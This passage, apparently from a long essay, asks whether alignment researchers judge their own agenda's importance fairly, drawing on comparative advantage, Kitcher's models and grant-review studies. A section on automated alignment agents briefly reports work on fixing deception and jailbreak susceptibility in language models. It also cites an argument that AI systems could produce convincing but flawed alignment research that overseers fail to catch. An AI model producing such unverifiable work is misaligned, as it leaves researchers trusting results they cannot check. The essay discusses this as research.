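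People who are recruiting, by contrast, are tempted to understate the skills their agenda needs. Nanda and Smith's *A Barebones Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability Prerequisites* tells newcomers that people "wildly overestimate the actual core skills required". This may well be right, since mechanistic interpretability has plenty of teaching material and a beginner can run small experiments quickly and cheaply. But Nanda also takes on trainees, and a guide meant to be unintimidating is likely to emphasize the skills people can do without. Someone who has the skills to start may also still not be a strong fit for the work.

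If the real requirements are lower than the researcher thinks, some of her false no's come from underestimating fit. In the example, raising the game theorist's fit for interpretability from 0.3 to 0.8 raises interpretability's score from 3 to 8, above the alternative's 7.2, so she should recommend interpretability. She ought to be able to name the skill the game theorist lacks and say roughly how long it takes to learn.

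### When AI does more of the work

AI systems now do a growing share of the programming and experiments that used to keep outsiders away. If a game theorist can delegate this work to an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out long tasks by itself, then inexperience with neural networks may matter less. Two studies from the summer of 2026 suggest that this depends heavily on the kind of research.

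In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for training methods to correct ten known faults in language models, such as deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes and received a score on three to five benchmarks. It then shared the result with the other agents and tried again. Chen and colleagues kept another benchmark hidden to check that the improvements were genuine.

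The best methods reduced all ten faults, and the improvements carried over to the hidden benchmarks and to models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, each with a paper on at least one of the faults, had up to eight hours to devise a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven faults, and the agents found a better method for each of those faults, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the untreated model and a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20%.

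The contest favored the agents because they could revise their methods after seeing the scores and the humans couldn't. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, which inflates it. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison. They also found that instruction-following scores fell on all ten faults, by around 10 points on several, though never by enough to fail their check for lost capability.

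Chen and colleagues also started 30 new runs from one of the human ideas and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. An experienced researcher's suggestion apparently helped little as a starting point, at least once the agents had read the literature. That literature contains years of work by specialists, so the result shows only that the agents could get enough expertise from published papers, not that they needed none. Wen, Qiu and colleagues had similar success in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, where their agents outperformed human researchers on another well-specified problem, training a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one.

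Benchmarks made all of this possible by letting an agent tell within an hour or so whether an idea had worked. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents without this quick feedback. They gave agents the central question from each of two unpublished conference papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when a model for tabular data meets unfamiliar data. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing for experiments and access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing them for a conference.

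They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments almost without help, although most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed beforehand expected them to get stuck on errors. Their first hypotheses resembled the original authors' early ideas, but they tested these on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and dropped the ambitious hypotheses within about ten hours. When AI reviewers pointed out serious flaws, the agents mostly added caveats, and they finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

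Two papers are a very small sample, the graders knew an AI had written what they were reading, and some members of the core team are publicly sceptical that runaway AI self-improvement will happen soon. Kirgis and colleagues reran one question with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw most of the same failures. They plan to test newer models, which may do better.

Both studies relied mainly on Claude Opus 4.8, so the difference between their results probably comes more from the task than the model. The agents did well when someone had already defined success, and badly when they had to judge whether an approach was worth pursuing. That judgement is close to what employers in the MATS interviews called research taste. The employers also said that senior engineers get more out of AI tools than juniors do, because seniors notice badly designed code that juniors would accept. They expect less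 demand for junior technical workers within two to five years, and MATS concludes that automation may raise the standard people have to meet.

The ability to check results may become the hardest kind of expertise to do without. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) argues that alignment research includes vague tasks that people find hard to supervise. Even without trying to deceive anyone, AI systems could produce convincing work on these tasks that contains serious errors, and researchers would then be confident in an AI they had failed to align. A game theorist who uses an agent to run interpretability experiments would struggle to notice such errors.

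Neither Chen's group nor Kirgis's compared outsiders with specialists when both used an agent. The interpretability researcher needs that comparison before she advises the game theorist. For now, her claim that outsiders lack the expertise is weakest for work with a clear measure of success and a good literature, and stronger where someone has to choose the question or judge the answer.

Automation can also change the importance of an agenda. In their study, Chen and colleagues paid human researchers $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour. If agents can find fixes for well-measured faults at that price, a game theorist could join that work more easily than before, but one more person proposing fixes would also add less. That might give the researcher a new reason to advise the game theorist against the agenda, and it would also weaken the researcher's own reason to pursue it.

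## Why a field may want different people on different agendas

People, as well as cheap AI agents, can supply all the work an agenda needs. If enough people already work on interpretability, the researcher could reasonably advise the next person to work on something else, even if that person would be better at interpretability than at the alternative. Asking her about a neutral researcher wouldn't help, because she would give that person the same advice. On this view, the skill-swap test is the wrong test, because nobody can say whether a person should join an agenda without knowing who already works on it and what everyone else would do.

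### Carlie and Dave

80,000 Hours explains the point with two people, Carlie and Dave, who are choosing between research and outreach. The table shows how much each would produce.

| Person | Research | Outreach |
|---|---|---|
| Carlie | 2 | 7 |
| Dave | 1 | 4 |

If each role had room for both people, both should do outreach, for a total of 11. But suppose each role has only one place, so that a second person adds nothing. If Carlie does outreach and Dave does research, they produce 7 + 1 = 8. If they swap, they produce 2 + 4 = 6. Dave should therefore do research, although he is worse at it than Carlie and is himself better at outreach. Moving from outreach to research lowers Carlie's output by 5 but Dave's by only 3.

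Dave's single-player advantage is outreach, but his comparative advantage, the option he should take once he and Carlie divide the work, is research. Personal fit favors outreach instead, because he is 57% as productive as Carlie there and only 50% as productive in research.

Suppose a small institute has one post in interpretability and one in research on cooperation between AI systems. The interpretability researcher would produce 7 in interpretability and 2 in cooperation, and a newcomer would produce 4 and 1. If he asks her which post to take, she should say cooperation, because the two of them then produce 8 in total rather than 6. She is right even though he will be a quarter as productive there as in interpretability, whereas the surgeon who sends a lawyer to the legal department is sending him where he does his best work. A researcher can therefore be right to advise someone against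 joining her agenda when it is important but already has the people it can use.

### When other people's choices matter

Few agendas have exactly one place, but the example only needs diminishing returns, meaning that each extra person adds less than the one before. 80,000 Hours also tries a version like this, in which total value is the square root of all the research plus the square root of all the outreach. If the numbers in the table are amounts of work, Carlie in outreach and Dave in research gives √7 + √1, or about 3.65. Swapping them gives 3.41, and putting both in outreach gives 3.32. Dave should still do research, but his choice matters much less than in the original example.

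The advice also depends on whether the roles need each other, as an event needs marketing to draw an audience and marketing needs an event to promote. One way to represent this is to multiply the two people's outputs instead of adding them. Putting Carlie in outreach and Dave in research then gives 7 × 1 = 7, but swapping them gives 2 × 4 = 8, so the advice reverses. (80,000 Hours avoids the reversal by giving Dave 3 for outreach in this part of its article.) When outputs multiply, the best assignment depends on the ratio between each person's abilities, and Dave is four times as good at outreach as at research, while Carlie is only three and a half times as good.

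Alignment agendas could easily depend on each other in this way. For example, it may be impossible to tell whether an AI system intends to keep a bargain without looking inside it. Cooperation research would then be worth more if interpretability research went well. Even an adviser who knew exactly how good everyone was would also need to know how the agendas' results combine, which is currently guesswork.

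Finally, people have to respond to one another's choices. If Dave insists on outreach whatever happens, Carlie adds nothing by joining him and 2 by doing research, so she should do research even though she is much better at outreach. Similarly, if students keep entering interpretability whatever they are advised, an established interpretability researcher may be the one who should leave. 80,000 Hours thinks people respond less when they haven't heard what is needed, care more about enjoying their work, or disagree about what is best. Alignment researchers disagree even about the aim, so each can expect the others to respond only partly.

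### Convenient appeals to comparative advantage

People often use "comparative advantage" to mean the thing they do best, which ignores demand. *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at*, an essay on hiring for the Centre for Effective Altruism, describes possible applicants who believe they are the best in the world at optimising their employer's obscure database, and conclude that they should stay there and leave the Centre's jobs to others. But the world may need a mediocre graphic designer at a good charity more than it needs a superb optimiser of that database.

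An interpretability researcher makes a mistake if she calls interpretability her comparative advantage just because she is better at it than at anything else. Comparative advantage also depends on what the field lacks and what other people could do about it.

The essay goes further, arguing that the concept misleads people more often than it helps them, because applicants rarely know who else is available. It makes an exception for two friends who are the only candidates for the same two jobs. 80,000 Hours describes a similar case from its early days. Benjamin Todd and a man called Matt were each considering whether to run the organisation or earn money to fund it. They judged that Todd would run it better and Matt could earn more, so Todd became chief executive, although, leaving Matt aside, he might have had more impact as a donor.

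Todd and Matt had two people and two jobs to compare. To know her comparative advantage within alignment, a researcher would need to know how good hundreds of people would be at every agenda they might join. She will have to guess most of this, so she can guess whatever suits her. If she wants to stay in interpretability, for example, she can assume that the cooperation researchers would be hopeless at it, and nobody is likely to prove her wrong.

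She can also choose whom to compare people with. 80,000 Hours worries that people compare themselves with their friends, who tend to share their skills. Someone surrounded by excellent interpretability researchers may decide they have no special talent for interpretability, even if hardly anyone in the wider field could do what they do. In the skill-swap test, the researcher may be tempted to use a different comparison group for each person. She finds herself indispensable because she compares herself with alignment researchers in general, most of whom have never studied a network's internals, but she finds that the game theorist would add little because she compares him with the best people on her own team.

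Using the same group for both people removes the worst of this problem. 80,000 Hours also recommends asking the people who hire how much better a candidate is than the runner-up, and what the runner-up would do if rejected. Application results also provide some evidence. One software engineer replied to the essay that he had had little luck with engineering jobs at effective altruist organisations but kept winning small prizes in their writing contests. He wondered whether the movement already had enough engineers.

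The right comparison group includes people who haven't joined the field yet. A skill that is scarce among alignment researchers today may be common in five years if every training programme now teaches it, so a newcomer who spends two of those years learning it could finish just as the shortage ends.

### Important for the field, or for the next researcher

Much of the disagreement about the test comes from the ambiguity of the word "important". A researcher who calls interpretability the most important agenda may mean that the field would lose the most if nobody worked on it, or that the next researcher would do the most good there. The working formula uses the second meaning, but people seldom say which one they mean when they talk about their own agendas.

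80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* advises members of a community to look for the worthwhile option that others are neglecting most, rather than the one that seems best in general. It suggests that even if everyone agreed about priorities, only about 40% of people should work in the most effective area, though this figure could easily be off by ten percentage points or more. The estimate concerns whole causes, such as global health, but it implies that an adviser could agree with someone about what matters most and still direct most people to something else.

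The philosopher Philip Kitcher worked out mathematically how a field might divide its researchers among methods. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), he imagined chemists trying to find the structure of a very important molecule. They all agree, correctly, that X-ray crystallography is more likely to succeed than building models by guesswork. Being rational, they all choose crystallography, and they still haven't found the structure. They would have done better if some of them had built models instead.

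In one of his models, the probability that a method succeeds with n workers is

p × (1 − e^(−kn))

where p is its chance of success with unlimited workers and k measures how quickly extra workers help. Kitcher assumes, to keep the algebra simple, that the two methods can't both succeed. If N people are available, the best number to put on the more promising method is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

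or all of them, if the formula gives more than N.

Suppose two alignment agendas, interpretability and cooperation, have a p of 0.6 and 0.3, and k is 0.05 for both. In a field of ten people, the formula gives about 12 for interpretability, more than the field has, so all ten should work on it. In a field of 100 it gives 57, and the other 43 should work on cooperation. The advice to the next person changes because the field has grown, even though both agendas are as promising as before.

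| People on interpretability / cooperation | Chance that one of them succeeds |
|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 60% |
| 80 / 20 | 78% |
| 57 / 43 | 83% |

Suppose the field is at 80 / 20, and a newcomer who would be equally good at either agenda asks the interpretability researcher for advice. Interpretability supplies 59 of the 78 percentage points, so the field would lose far more by abandoning it than by abandoning cooperation. But one more person would add about 0.05 points to interpretability and 0.54 to cooperation, so she should recommend cooperation. She passes the test if she meant that interpretability is the most important agenda for the field as a whole, but fails if she meant that it is the most important for the next researcher, because her advice would then contradict her claim.

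She could also make the opposite mistake and recommend interpretability because the field depends heavily on it. That would be a false yes, because interpretability is not the more important agenda for the person asking.

At a 57/43 split, the next person would add almost the same amount to either agenda. If a field had already divided its work perfectly, no agenda would be clearly the most important for a neutral newcomer, so the advice could depend on fit alone.

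An agenda doesn't necessarily need the next person just because few people work on it. Kitcher also considers methods that progress slowly until they have a critical mass of workers. On his curve, if an agenda reaches its full potential with 40 people, the first person adds about 0.2% of that potential and the twenty-first adds 3.7%. A researcher who sends one game theorist to an agenda nobody works on may be wasting his effort, though she might be right to send ten. Kitcher notes that a laboratory director can solve this problem by moving the whole laboratory at once.

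Kitcher also considers scientists who care only about winning a prize, and who switch methods whenever a less crowded one gives them a better chance of it. With the numbers above, they would settle at about 72 / 28 and have an 81% chance of success, much higher than that of the chemists who all chose the best method. He also thinks it was good for geology that a few people kept defending continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when the evidence seemed to be against it. A researcher who stubbornly exaggerates the importance of a neglected agenda may likewise be useful to the field, even though her claims about it are false.

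How much a real field gains from spreading out is less certain. Kitcher's workers are interchangeable, and he chose his curves for illustration. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) argued in *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor* that Weisberg and Muldoon's well-known later case for the division of labour contained errors and hadn't shown any epistemic reasons for dividing labour.

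Alignment research staffing does look lopsided. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people work full-time on technical AI safety. It counts 122 staff at the organisations it classes under interpretability and 11 at those under multi-agent alignment, the nearest category to cooperation between AI systems. These figures are very rough, because the headcounts are partly intuitive guesses from team pages and LinkedIn, and each organisation gets only one category. As a result, all 40 people counted at Anthropic appear under interpretability and nobody at Google DeepMind does.

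Nanda seems to distinguish the two meanings in practice. According to Wiblin's summary of their July 2025 interview, he thinks mechanistic interpretability is probably too popular relative to other alignment research, in part because people are drawn to the romance of understanding an alien mind. But he told 80,000 Hours that he didn't want investment in it massively scaled down, and he thinks it still needs people, partly because some are much better suited to it than to anything else. He can consistently hold that interpretability is valuable to the field and that a typical newcomer should work on something else.

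### Naming the agenda that needs people more

A researcher who says her field should divide its labour ought to be able to name an agenda that needs the next newcomer more than hers does. If she can't, she has no reason to send that person elsewhere.

If the interpretability researcher recommends another agenda, such as cooperation, the questioner can ask a cooperation researcher about the same newcomer. If the cooperation researcher says "yes, we need people", the two answers agree, and the interpretability researcher gave hers despite her own interest in recruiting. If each recommends the other's agenda, or each recommends their own, at least one of them is wrong about where the newcomer would add more.

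The argument also applies to her, since she is one of the 80 in the 80 / 20 split. The field would gain if she moved to cooperation, unless she is several times as productive in interpretability. After years of practice she may well be, and she would face obstacles to moving that a newcomer doesn't. *Some Remarks on the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2015) discusses the practical difficulties of reallocating scientists from one method to another. So it can be reasonable for her to stay and steer newcomers elsewhere.

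She may object that nobody knows who is working on what well enough to say where the next person should go. An early survey of the field, *shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, said there was almost no common knowledge of who was doing what and why. Arb Research produced a later map using only public information, and admits that the map mostly captures work on problems that people can already write papers about. Her answer will be partly a guess, but a cooperation researcher can at least correct her if she has guessed wrong about cooperation.

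## Do specialists favour their own field from knowledge or from bias?

An interpretability researcher who sincerely overrates interpretability will recommend it to a neutral researcher, to a student and perhaps to the game theorist as well, so she passes the test each time. If cooperation between AI systems is actually more important, all of these passes are false positives.

The skill-swap test can miss bias because the judge answers both questions from the same two estimates of importance. Suppose the true figures are 5 for interpretability and 8 for cooperation, but she works on interpretability and overrates it by a factor of two. She then believes the figures are 10 and 8, so she is equally confident in claiming that interpretability matters more and in advising a differently skilled researcher to pursue it. Her two answers agree because they share the same error, so their agreement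 doesn't show that her estimates are right.

Differences in fit give the other person a little protection from an adviser's bias. A game theorist with a fit of 0.8 for interpretability and 1.2 for cooperation should choose interpretability only if it is more than 1.5 times as important. Suppose the true importance of interpretability is 5 and that of cooperation is 8. If the adviser overrates interpretability by a factor of two, she believes the figures are 10 and 8 and still correctly recommends cooperation. If she overrates it by a factor of three, she believes they are 15 and 8 and recommends interpretability, where he would produce 4 instead of 9.6.

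So a yes is weaker evidence in a field where most of the mistaken researchers are sincere. The earlier calculation, which used ten agendas and invented rates, assumed that researchers who were wrong about their agenda would recommend it to an outsider 30% of the time. Suppose instead that the sincere ones say yes 80% of the time, as often as researchers who are right, and that those making disguised fit claims say yes only 10% of the time. The table shows how the result changes with the mix of these two mistaken groups. Each row starts from the 15% that the original claim gave us.

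| Share of mistaken researchers who are sincere | How often a mistaken researcher says yes | Probability that the agenda is the most important, after a yes |
|---|---|---|
| 29% | 30% | 32% |
| 50% | 45% | 24% |
| 90% | 73% | 16% |

In the last row the test has told us almost nothing.

Knowledge and bias would both lead specialists to rate their own field higher than outsiders do, so we can't tell from the higher rating which one caused it. An interpretability researcher can object to our calling her rating an overestimate, since she has spent years on the field and outsiders have read only a few papers. She may well be right. To check, we would need a record of whose ratings later proved correct. Alignment has no such record, but medical research has something close to one.

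### Grant reviewers at the National Institutes of Health

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds medical research on the advice of committees of working scientists, who often judge proposals close to their own research. The economist Danielle Li used NIH decisions to separate knowledge from bias. *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2017) concludes that reviewers are both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area, and that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias. Unless another source is named, the details and numbers below come from a May 2013 draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2013).

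The draft covers 93,558 applications between 1992 and 2005 for the R01, the NIH's main research grant, which averaged $1.7 million. Conflict-of-interest rules already kept an applicant's co-authors and colleagues out of the discussion, so Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the five years before the meeting.

Reviewers tend to cite good scientists, so an applicant they have cited may score well because of merit rather than favouritism. To separate the two explanations, Li used the fact that committees have both permanent and temporary members. Permanent members serve for four years and write most of the initial assessments, while temporary members come in as needed and have less influence. They are otherwise similar as scientists, and many people serve in both roles at different times. Li therefore compared applicants at the same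 meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members. Such applicants should be about equally good, but they differ in how much influence the reviewers close to their work have.

Li also needed to measure the quality of each application, including the ones the NIH rejected. R01 applicants usually submit research that is already well advanced, and they often publish it whether or not they get the money. Li matched each application to papers by the same applicant on the same topic, published within a year of the meeting, and counted their later citations. The grant could hardly have paid for work that appeared so soon. To check this measure, Li compared funded and unfunded applications with the same score, some of which missed out only because their part of the NIH had less to spend, and found no difference in measured quality.

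Bias and knowledge should leave different traces in these data. A biased reviewer helps every nearby applicant, good or bad. A knowledgeable one helps the good applicants and hurts the bad ones, because the reviewer can tell them apart. In invented numbers, the chances of funding might look like this:

| What closeness adds | Weak application | Strong application |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 30% |
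| Bias only | 15% | 35% |
| Knowledge only | 5% | 35% |
| Bias and knowledge | 10% | 40% |

Stripped of its controls, Li's equation is

chance of funding = a + b × quality + c × closeness + d × closeness × quality

where c measures bias and d measures knowledge. (The table uses a = 20, b = 10, and 5 for c and d where they apply, with quality set at −1 for a weak application and +1 for a strong one.)

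After controlling for merit, Li found that each additional permanent member who was close to an applicant raised the applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, or about 0.7 percentage points at the average success rate of 21.4%. Improving the application by a quarter of a standard deviation had the same effect. Without the control for merit, the increase was 15.3%, which suggests that most of what looks like favouritism towards nearby work is recognition of good work.

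The gain in knowledge looks larger. Funding decisions tracked quality over 50% more closely when at least one permanent member was close to the applicant. The paper's later 2015 version seems to have lowered this figure, since other researchers cite it for a gain of 30%. The draft estimates that the quality of funded research would have fallen by two to three per cent if committees had treated close applicants like any others, which would have removed both the bias and the knowledge. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), a summary of the published paper, puts the loss at around 3%.

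This is modestly good news for the specialist. Li may also have underestimated the bias. If a whole scientific community overvalues a topic, its members will cite papers on that topic too often, and favouring those papers will look like good judgement. Alignment researchers would face the same problem if they judged an agenda by how often other alignment researchers cite it.

In Li's theoretical model, a reviewer gets a personal bonus, B, when the committee funds work close to the reviewer's own. The reviewer therefore recommends such work whenever its expected quality exceeds U − B, where U is the value of the best other use of the money. The committee can't observe the quality, but it knows about the reviewer's incentive. When B is small, the committee follows the advice, because the reviewer's knowledge is worth having even if some mediocre projects get funded. When B is large enough,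 the committee does better to ignore the reviewer. Similarly, how much a student should listen to an interpretability researcher about interpretability depends on how badly the researcher wants recruits, which the student can only guess.

Bias can also discourage researchers who expect it, an effect that a count of citations would miss. In Love's *when the experts are biased*, an article on the working paper, Li asks whether a researcher who expects reviewers to be biased against her field will put as much effort into her research or her application. A game theorist who expects alignment funders to prefer interpretability might never develop the cooperation project that would have changed the funders' minds.

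### Reviewers who are harder on work close to their own

Other studies of grant review found that specialists give lower scores to work near their own. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment inside a real competition for ideas about endocrine-related disease at an American medical school. Each of 142 researchers scored the likely impact of 15 proposals, randomly assigned from a pool of 150, on a scale from 1 to 10. Reviewers and applicants didn't know each other's identities.

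A professional librarian tagged every proposal with the standard keywords of medical publishing. Boudreau and colleagues measured each reviewer's distance from a proposal by comparing these keywords with those on the reviewer's own papers. The most distant reviewers scored proposals about 1.1 points higher than the closest ones did, or 0.9 points after adjusting for some reviewers being more generous overall. This is a large effect, even given how much scores for the same proposal varied.

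Boudreau and colleagues considered whether reviewers were marking down their competitors. In that case they would expect reviewers to be sharply harsher on the proposals closest to their own work, or harshness to vary with seniority, and they found neither. They think it more likely that specialists notice more in a proposal, and that most of the extra things they notice are faults. For example, any doctor can see the value of a treatment for diabetes, but it may take an endocrinologist to notice that the planned experiment won't work.

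Reviewers who claimed more expertise in a proposal's topic were again harsher in a study where they knew who had written it, which might have restored the favouritism. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson, 2016) covered 1,450 such reviews, with reviewers rating their own expertise. Scores differed by 0.84 points on a scale from 1 to 5 across the full range of expertise. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because nearly all the reviewers were specialists to some degree and they were not randomly assigned.

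Two details complicate the specialist's defence. Expertise made less difference to the scores when the reviewer or the applicant was senior, and Gallo and colleagues suggest that senior reviewers may let an applicant's reputation make up for weaknesses in the proposal. More expert reviewers also didn't agree with each other more often. Of the applications whose average score was good enough to deserve funding, the two reviewers agreed that the application deserved it in only 33% of cases when both were more expert, and in 35% when they were less expert. If expertise simply made reviewers more accurate, we might expect the more expert pairs to agree more often.

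### Why the findings can both be right

The studies measured different kinds of closeness in different settings.

| Study | Who counts as close | Did reviewers know the applicant's name? | What the study measured | Effect of closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li | A reviewer who had cited the applicant | Yes | A committee's decision | More favourable |
| Boudreau and colleagues | A reviewer who had published on similar topics | No | One reviewer's score | Less favourable |
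| Gallo and colleagues | A reviewer who claimed expertise on the topic | Yes | One reviewer's score | Less favourable |

Hiding names can't be the whole explanation, because the reviewers in the last row knew the names and were still harsh. How "close" is defined probably matters more. A reviewer who has cited someone has usually found that person's work useful, but a reviewer who works on the same topic may think most of the work on it is poor. Committees may also matter, because a scientist could notice faults in a proposal, give it a middling score in private, and then argue in the meeting that the applicant has solved such problems before.

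A researcher can therefore criticise individual projects severely and still be loyal to the people and ideas behind them. Many interpretability researchers are probably like this. The one in our example may harshly criticise most of the interpretability papers she reads and still believe that alignment needs interpretability most. Her severity shows that she has standards, but it doesn't show that she ranks whole agendas fairly.

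### From proposals to whole fields

No reviewer in these studies had to say whether one field of medicine mattered more than another. Each NIH committee covers a theme, such as cell signalling, and Li compared applicants at the same meeting. Boudreau and colleagues warn that the distances in their experiment resemble those between subfields rather than separate fields, and interpretability and game theory are further apart than that.

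A specialist's bias towards her own field distorts her comparisons between fields, but if the bias is constant, it cancels out when she compares projects within her field. Suppose she doubles the value of every interpretability project. The doubling doesn't change how she ranks them, and her knowledge makes that ranking better than an outsider's. But when she compares interpretability with cooperation, she doubles the value of interpretability alone, which skews the comparison in its favour. So we can trust her a good deal about which interpretability project a student should choose and still doubt her view that the student should choose interpretability.

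Her knowledge is also lopsided. Suppose she can typically estimate the importance of interpretability to within a factor of 1.5, but that of cooperation only to within a factor of 4. If the two errors are independent, we combine them by adding the squares of their logarithms, which makes her estimate of the ratio of their importance accurate to within a factor of about 4.2. Learning everything about interpretability would only reduce that factor to 4. A month of reading about cooperation would improve her estimate far more, even though she would still be a beginner.

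The harshness that Boudreau and colleagues found could instead lead her to underrate her own field. She knows why a dozen interpretability methods failed but has probably never heard of the equivalent failures in cooperation research, so she may overrate that agenda. If she still ranks her own field first after seeing all its faults, her ranking would deserve more weight than that of a specialist who has seen only the field's successes. But this applies only if she has looked at the alternatives closely enough to judge them.

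New agendas may get low ratings from specialists and outsiders alike. Boudreau and colleagues measured a proposal's novelty by how many of its keyword pairs had never appeared together in the medical literature, and the most novel fifth of proposals got markedly lower scores. Reviewers who worked close to a novel proposal's topic scored it no higher than those who worked further away. The low scores may have been right, since unusual ideas often fail. But an interpretability researcher who rates a young agenda low could be reacting to its strangeness, and a colleague from a third field might make the same mistake.

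In Li's data, replacing specialists with neutral outsiders would have removed the bias but also lost the specialists' knowledge, which mattered slightly more. A funder could instead let interpretability researchers rank the interpretability projects, and ask a mixed group that includes some of them to divide the money between agendas. Members of that group would still have opposite biases and unequal knowledge, so it would help to know whose opinions to discount.

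### Telling insider knowledge from bias

Lewis, whose argument about suspicious coincidences supported the test, imagines Oliver giving Eleanor the specialist's answer, that people involved in the opera have inside knowledge of how much good it does. Lewis suggests three kinds of evidence that could help Eleanor decide.

She could check how well insiders predict the answers to related questions. If opera people regularly predict changes in expert opinion before anyone else does, they probably know something others don't. Interpretability has had at least one such change, when Google DeepMind's team gave up on completely reverse-engineering networks. Anyone who had predicted that in writing two years earlier, whether a researcher in the field or an outsider, would deserve more trust about what the field can do next.

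A specialist may be excellent at predicting which experiments will work and have no idea whether working experiments will make AI systems safer. Her case for favouring her own field depends on the second ability, which is much harder to check because most of the systems that would settle the matter don't exist yet. The best available substitute may be to ask interpretability and cooperation researchers to forecast results in both fields. If the interpretability researchers did better than the cooperation researchers on interpretability and no worse on cooperation, their comparison of the two fields would deserve some weight.

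Eleanor could also look at which causes informed people switch to. If the better thinkers tend to switch from the opera to the Against Malaria Foundation, that is evidence against the opera and against the idea that its supporters have special knowledge. For alignment, we would look for experienced people who changed agendas because they changed their minds about which work was more important. Daniel Tan's departure from mechanistic interpretability doesn't count, since he left mainly for lack of motivation.

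Lewis is wary of this kind of evidence, including a case that favours his own side. It seems to him that more people move from global poverty to far-future causes than the reverse, and that people working on the far future are generally better informed. This could be because the arguments for the far future are better, or because far more people have heard of global poverty. Someone who would find both causes persuasive will usually meet poverty first, and so will move towards the far future whichever cause is more important. And because far-future causes are obscure, the people who find them tend to be well read.

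The same thing would happen between a large agenda and a small one. The earlier rough headcount had 122 people in interpretability and 11 in multi-agent alignment. If a tenth of each group switched to the other, about 12 people would leave interpretability and one would join it, and an observer might conclude that informed opinion was turning against interpretability. Comparing rates corrects for group size but not for selection. People in multi-agent alignment had probably already heard of interpretability and turned it down, so few of them would move later, while many people in interpretability may be hearing about multi-agent alignment for the first time.

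Lewis's last suggestion is to compare people who met the same ideas in a different order. If people who knew the opera before they thought about human welfare are more likely to call it best for welfare than people who came to it afterwards, something other than the arguments is affecting their judgement. Suppose 70% of researchers who learned interpretability before game theory call interpretability the more important agenda, but only 40% of those who learned game theory first do. Both groups now know both subjects, so knowledge alone shouldn't produce a 30-point gap. The gap doesn't show which group is biased, though, and both could be.

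Selection also complicates this, because people choose what to study first. A student already convinced that interpretability matters most would naturally begin with it, and observers would wrongly attribute that earlier belief to the student's first impression of the field. Lewis, who usually favours giving weight to what other informed people think, says effects like these make it "deeply perplexing" to tell from the pattern of people's beliefs which side has the better arguments.

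A training programme could remove this difficulty by teaching every student both agendas in a random order, then asking which one an additional researcher should join. If the order greatly affected their answers, we would have good reason to distrust strong opinions among newcomers. We would learn less about the interpretability researcher, because a few weeks of teaching can't give students the knowledge she says justifies her view.

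## Does thinking as an adviser improve the judgement?

The interpretability researcher enjoys looking inside networks and has a good job doing it, but neither fact is a reason for the game theorist to take up interpretability. The skill-swap test assumes that she will set both facts aside when she advises him, and so judge the two agendas more clearly than when she explains her own choice. Psychologists have run many experiments comparing the advice people give with the choices they make for themselves, and the results only partly support this assumption.

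At least one irrelevant influence seems to disappear when people give advice. *Advice versus choice* (Dana and Cain, 2015) reviews research on why people advise others to do things they wouldn't do themselves. In one experiment it describes, people choosing whom to help through a charity favoured attractive recipients, although they said that need should matter more. People advising others where to give showed no such preference. A disguised fit claim is a similar mistake, because the researcher's enjoyment affects her judgement even though she would agree that it is no measure of importance.

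Dana and Cain also report that patients who ask themselves what they would tell someone else to do are more likely to get a second opinion, and end up with better treatment. This evidence is unusually useful because most experiments on advice show only that advice differs from choice, not which is better.

### Ideals for others and practicalities for oneself

The experiments closest to the skill-swap test concern decisions in which an ideal conflicts with something more practical. In *Idealistic Advice and Pragmatic Choice* (Danziger, Montal and Barkan, 2012), 115 students either chose a partner for a university assignment or advised another student who had to choose. Ben usually finishes his work on time but doesn't always make people feel comfortable giving their opinions. Adam, the idealistic option, usually makes people feel comfortable giving their opinions but doesn't always finish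 his work on time. Advisers favoured Adam more than choosers did.

Another 156 students considered the case of a biology graduate who has always wanted to be a doctor. After applying twice, the graduate gets into medical school, but also has a well-paid job offer from a pharmaceutical company. Advisers mostly recommended medical school, and choosers mostly took the job.

| Decision | Choosers who took the idealistic option | Advisers who recommended it |
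|---|---|---|
| Partner for an assignment | 52.4% | 76% |
| Medical school or a well-paid job | 42.8% | 69.4% |
| Volunteering for unpaid experiments | 36% | 100% |
| Real dilemmas that students recalled | 34.8% | 51.4% |

The last two rows involve real decisions. In the volunteering study, 83 students played an online guessing game with someone secretly working for the experimenters. During the game, she either asked them to take part in a doctoral student's unpaid experiments or asked whether she should do so herself. When the experiments were the following week, choosers offered an average of 6 minutes and advisers recommended 44. When the experiments were three months away and the volunteer would be needed only if somebody cancelled, choosers offered 27 minutes and advisers recommended 39. Most of the gap closed once the choosers no longer expected to give up an evening.

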